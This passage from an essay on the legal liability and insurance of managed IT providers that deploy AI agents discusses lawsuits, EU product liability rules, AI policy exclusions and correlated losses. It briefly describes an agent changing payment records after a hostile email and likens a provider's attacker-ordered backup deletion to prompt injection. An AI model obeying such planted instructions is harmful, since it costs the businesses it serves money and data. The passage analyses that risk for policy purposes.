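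But the cap did not apply to a "willful and wanton" breach of contract, and a jury found that the alarm company had committed one. An appeals court later upheld that finding but reversed the damages award, according to SDM's *Is an Arson Fire Foreseeable*. An MSP might face a similar claim if it knew its console was exposed and ignored repeated warnings, but probably not if it had merely overlooked a permission.

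Courts elsewhere can be less strict about enforcing liability caps. In England, a court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in a company's standard terms.

### Clorox and its help desk

The biggest current case involves Clorox, the American maker of bleach and other household products, and Cognizant, the IT company it had paid to run its service desk since 2013. In August 2023 a hacker phoned the desk, pretended to be an employee and asked for new login details. Carrier Management (2025) describes partial transcripts in which Cognizant's staff allegedly reset passwords without asking for an employee number or a manager's name.

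Clorox is suing Cognizant for $380 million. More than $49 million of that is for repair costs, and most of the rest is for lost revenue, according to Business Today's *Clorox blames Cognizant for cyberattack, sues for $380M* (2025). CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication* reports that Clorox also wants punitive damages.

Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it only for a narrow set of help desk services and that it performed them reasonably. Cyber Daily reports that Cognizant also blames Clorox's "inept internal cyber security system." In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the lawsuit proceed, according to *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026).

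Both arguments could be partly right. A help desk shouldn't give a caller a password just for asking, and a large company should be able to keep operating after one password is stolen. An AI agent that resets passwords could make the same mistake as Cognizant's staff for sixty clients in one night.

Clorox can pay for years of litigation and has recordings of the calls, advantages that a dental clinic wouldn't have. If an agent had reset the passwords, the evidence would be a log instead of a recording, and the MSP or the vendor might control it.

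### Cases involving smaller losses

Insurers can also sue providers. After an insurer pays a claim, it can usually try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, a process called subrogation. In April 2024, ransomware hit CoWorx, a staffing company. Its insurer, Chubb's ACE American unit, paid more than $500,000 and sued two of CoWorx's providers in September 2025.

ACE sued Congruity 360, which supplied the virtual computers that ran CoWorx's web applications, and Trustwave, which monitored CoWorx's security. Bloomberg Law's *Chubb Unit Sues Data, Cyber Firms Over Ransomware Costs* (2025) reports ACE's claim that Congruity never set up two-factor login, although its contract clearly required it. These are allegations, and Law360's *ACE AMERICAN INSURANCE COMPANY v. CONGRUITY 360, LLC et al* (2025) lists no news of a ruling.

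Lawsuits by insurers could do more for small firms than the firms' own, because an insurer has lawyers and investigators and can spread their cost over many claims. According to National Law Review (2025), insurers are increasingly checking whether a security provider's failure led to a loss. But Ace Cloud Hosting, which has no connection to ACE American, requires its clients to waive their insurers' right to sue it. SDM's *Breach of Contract* describes an alarm company that was dismissed from an insurer's lawsuit because of a similar waiver, and another that had no such waiver and had to go to trial.

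The case closest to an ordinary MSP and its client is probably *Mastagni Holstedt v. LanTech*, filed in Sacramento in 2024. Mastagni Holstedt, a 42-lawyer firm, hired LanTech to look after its computers. The Black Basta group then attacked the firm with ransomware, and the firm says it had to pay a ransom. It wants more than $1 million, according to MSSP Alert's *Law Firm Sues MSP Over Black Basta Ransomware Attack*. Business of Tech's *Law Firm Targets IT Company and Acronis in Lawsuit Over Ransomware Breach* (2024) reports that the firm also sued LanTech's former owner and the backup company Acronis, which has denied the claims against it. No outcome seems to be public.

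The law firm says its agreement with LanTech was oral, according to Halcyon's *MSP and Vendor Named in Lawsuit Following Ransomware Attack* (2024). This could help the firm, because there may be no written cap on LanTech's liability, but it also makes LanTech's promises harder to prove. It is a little surprising that lawyers would buy IT services this way, and smaller businesses are unlikely to be more careful.

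Clients sometimes win lawsuits against their IT providers. In 2023 a jury found a provider liable for breach of contract and fraud after criminals stole millions of dollars from a family-owned investment company during a months-long attack. The provider had failed to notice the attack, then said it had no duty to stop it. The award was $3.4 million before interest and fees, according to *Won a jury verdict for a family-owned investment company following a cyberattack* (2023) by WTO, the law firm that won the case.

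The provider, All Copy Products, then had to argue with its own insurer, again ACE American. The insurer refused to pay and called the provider's settlement with its client a way to "create insurance coverage," according to Law360's *ACE American Insurance Company v. All Copy Products, Inc. et al* (2024). The provider and the insurer agreed to settle in January 2026, more than two years after the verdict, as Bloomberg Law's *Chubb Unit, IT Services Firm Settle Cyber Breach Coverage Case* (2026) reports.

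None of these lawsuits is about an AI agent. The closest may be one described in *Cloud Provider Deleted Backup Data During Hack, Suit Says* (Manganis, 2025), in which a robotics company alleges that Wasabi Technologies, a cloud storage provider, permanently deleted a backup because one of the attackers told it to. The alleged deletion resembles a successful prompt injection.

Published lawsuits also leave out most small losses. A bakery that loses $15,000 will rarely sue if a lawyer would cost more than that, so the lack of such cases is weak evidence that MSPs rarely cause small losses.

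### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products sold or put into service after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The maker of a defective product must pay for certain kinds of harm even if it wasn't careless, and it can't use a contract to avoid this.

The directive could also make claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to hand over evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can count as its manufacturer, so an integrator that heavily rebuilds an agent might become liable for it.

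But the directive compensates only individuals, not companies. It covers injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. The accounting practice therefore couldn't claim its $20,000. Its customers are individuals, but they probably couldn't claim their refunds either, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

If an agent deleted a note about an allergy at a dental clinic and the patient became ill, the patient could claim against the agent's maker. The clinic would still have to rely on its contract to recover its own losses.

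The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What insurance covers

An MSP usually needs two kinds of insurance. Cyber insurance mainly pays the costs of an attack on the MSP itself, though it often covers some claims by others. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions insurance, pays when clients claim that the MSP's mistakes cost them money.

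Ace Cloud Hosting promises to carry at least $1 million of professional liability insurance. This aggregate limit covers all claims in the policy period combined. If a break-in harmed sixty clients, each could get about $16,700 if they split $1 million evenly, and less if the MSP's legal fees also came out of the limit.

The contract requires clients to have $1 million of insurance too, including cyber cover, and their policies have to pay first. If the MSP is careless, its clients' premiums can therefore rise before its own do.

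Before selling a policy, insurers commonly ask about multi-factor login, backups, updates and monitoring. A business that answers incorrectly can lose its coverage. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, because the company had wrongly said it used multi-factor login throughout. The two sides then agreed to cancel it.

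The owner of a dental clinic would probably ask the MSP how to answer these questions. Ace Cloud Hosting offers to help with insurance applications but makes the client solely responsible for checking the answers. If a technician mistakenly writes that every account has two-step login, the clinic could lose its cover even though it had no way to check that answer.

Insurance could make MSPs more careful if insurers checked their consoles and charged careless MSPs more. It can also push them toward better contracts instead of better security. After the lawsuit against LanTech, Baird Holm's *The Ever Expanding Liability of Cyber Breaches* advised MSPs to limit their liability in writing, buy errors and omissions insurance and warn clients that breaches may still happen. It also recommended an offline backup, which would reduce the harm from a breach.

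### AI exclusions and new policies

Some insurers don't want to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability insurance, which covers harms such as injuries, property damage and defamation. Such an exclusion could matter if a clinic's chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice, but it would make little difference to the practice's stolen refunds, which general liability insurance wouldn't normally cover.

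A broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley is more worrying for MSPs. It is meant for policies such as professional liability insurance and removes coverage for almost any claim related to the use of AI. An MSP whose policy has this exclusion could sell agents to sixty clients with no insurance for the agents' mistakes.

Ace Cloud Hosting's contract increases this risk for the client because it also limits the client's remedy to the proceeds of "applicable insurance coverage." If the insurer excluded AI, the MSP could argue that it owes the practice nothing.

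Ordinary cyber insurance may not help much either. Policies often cover losses from unauthorized access, but the practice had authorized its agent to change records. An insurer might pay because the hostile email was an attack, or it might treat the loss as payment fraud, which often has a lower coverage limit. If the agent had guessed wrong with no attacker involved, the practice would have a weaker claim.

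Other insurers are offering cover for AI risks. The startup behind the AIUC-1 certificate arranges cover for companies whose agents pass its tests. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began working with insurers at Lloyd's of London to offer policies that cover claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Since 2024, Coalition has offered wording that confirms its cyber policies cover security failures caused by AI.

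These policies are useful partly because they give the insurer a reason to test the agent. But they mostly protect the company that sells or runs the agent, and they are too new for anyone to know whether insured agents cause fewer losses. A small business would still need to ask whether the policy covers a mistake in its own tenant, and whether the business would share the coverage limit with all the vendor's other customers.

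### Why shared agents worry insurers

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 small firms, and each has a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000 in any year. The insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $10 million, and the total will nearly always be between $7 million and $13 million. A premium of $1,000 per firm, plus a margin for expenses and unlucky years, is enough.

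Now suppose all 10,000 firms use the same agent, and the only risk is a 1 percent yearly chance that one fault harms them all. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $1 billion, or 100 years of premiums, in an average of one year out of 100. It would need to hold far more money in reserve, buy expensive cover from other insurers or limit what it pays for an event that harms many firms at once.

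Real losses lie between these extremes. Insurers worry about correlated loss partly because they often can't tell how correlated their customers' losses would be. A florist's application may not name its MSP's remote management tool, and even the florist may not know which model its agent uses.

Insurers have already responded to this problem in ordinary cyber insurance. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Microsoft blames the theft of ConnectWise's credential on a group aligned with the Chinese state, but the exclusion would probably not apply because the theft disrupted no country's essential services.

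### Whether liability would make MSPs careful

Contracts like Ace Cloud Hosting's make the MSP responsible for so little that liability gives it hardly any reason to take more care. Even without a cap on liability, a small MSP probably couldn't pay for a break-in that harmed all sixty clients. It might have little to sell except some laptops and its client list, which would be losing value as clients left.

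Proof is also difficult. In the example, the practice would have to show that the MSP should have chosen narrower permissions and that these would have prevented the loss. The MSP could blame the vendor's instructions, and the vendor could blame the model. Under Scott & Scott's template, the MSP owns the data the agent generates, which might include the agent's logs. The client can ask for a copy when the contract ends, but the MSP may delete the client's own data thirty days later.

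Providers can also blame the client, sometimes fairly. HeplerBroom's *Cyber Insurance Subrogation Claims* describes a lawsuit by ACE American against Accellion after a Boston law firm paid more than $2 million in ransom. Accellion said the law firm hadn't updated its contact details for emergency warnings. ACE said the firm had, and that Accellion should have updated its own system. They settled in December 2022. With an AI agent, a similar dispute might be over who turned off the review screen.

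Courts can reasonably take the client's conduct into account, but Ace Cloud Hosting's contract goes further by making a client that ignores a security recommendation responsible for any damage related to that refusal. To protect itself, an MSP could recommend many expensive precautions to every client, knowing that most will turn some of them down.

There is little evidence on whether lawsuits have made MSPs safer. Comparing MSPs in places with stricter and looser liability rules would help, but nobody seems to have done this.

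### Stronger insurance, records and vendor liability

A law could require MSPs to have insurance, as drivers must. Clients could then be paid even if an MSP ran out of money, and insurers would have a reason to inspect careless MSPs. But liability insurance pays only what the MSP legally owes. If the contract caps that at $10,800, the practice gets no more than $10,800, however large the policy is. The law would also have to restrict caps, for example by banning any cap below the amount of insurance available to each client.

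The limit would also have to be high enough for an incident that harms many clients at once. England requires many law firms to have £3 million of cover for each claim, but insurers can treat closely related claims as one. Under the same rule, sixty clients harmed in one break-in might have to share £3 million, or £50,000 each. An amount of £50,000 would cover many small firms' losses, if insurers would sell such policies without excluding AI.

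Better records would be cheaper. A contract could require the MSP and the vendor to keep an agent's logs for a year where neither can change them, and to give the client a copy after an incident. If the logs were missing, an arbitrator could presume that the company responsible for keeping them was at fault. This presumption, borrowed from the EU's directive, would give MSPs a reason not to turn logging off.

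Business of Tech predicts that a widely publicized incident involving an agent at many clients will lead to new contract terms by the end of 2027. These would require a list of the agents and other software with their own accounts, written limits on agents' permissions, and targets for how quickly the MSP can undo an agent's mistakes. Such terms would make it easier to prove that an MSP had broken a promise. MSPs could offer them before any such incident happens.

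Like regulation, liability could start higher up the chain, with vendors and toolmakers. A ruling by Delaware's Supreme Court in February 2026 may make them easier to sue. It let insurers combine many policyholders' losses from a ransomware attack when suing Blackbaud, a software company, according to Law360's *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery* (2026). A $15,000 loss might be too small for a lawsuit, but sixty such losses would total $900,000.

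Vendors' contracts also cap their liability, so grouping claims helps only if the caps leave enough to recover. The EU could go further by letting very small businesses claim under the Product Liability Directive, at least for lost data and the cost of restoring it. Vendors would probably raise their prices, but a small increase spread across all customers is easier to bear than a $100,000 loss that falls on one business.

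Making the vendor liable shouldn't free the MSP from all liability. The vendor should pay if someone steals the secret it stores, and the MSP should pay if it gives an agent access to every mailbox when one would have been enough. If the practice turns off the review screen after a clear warning, it should bear part of the loss.
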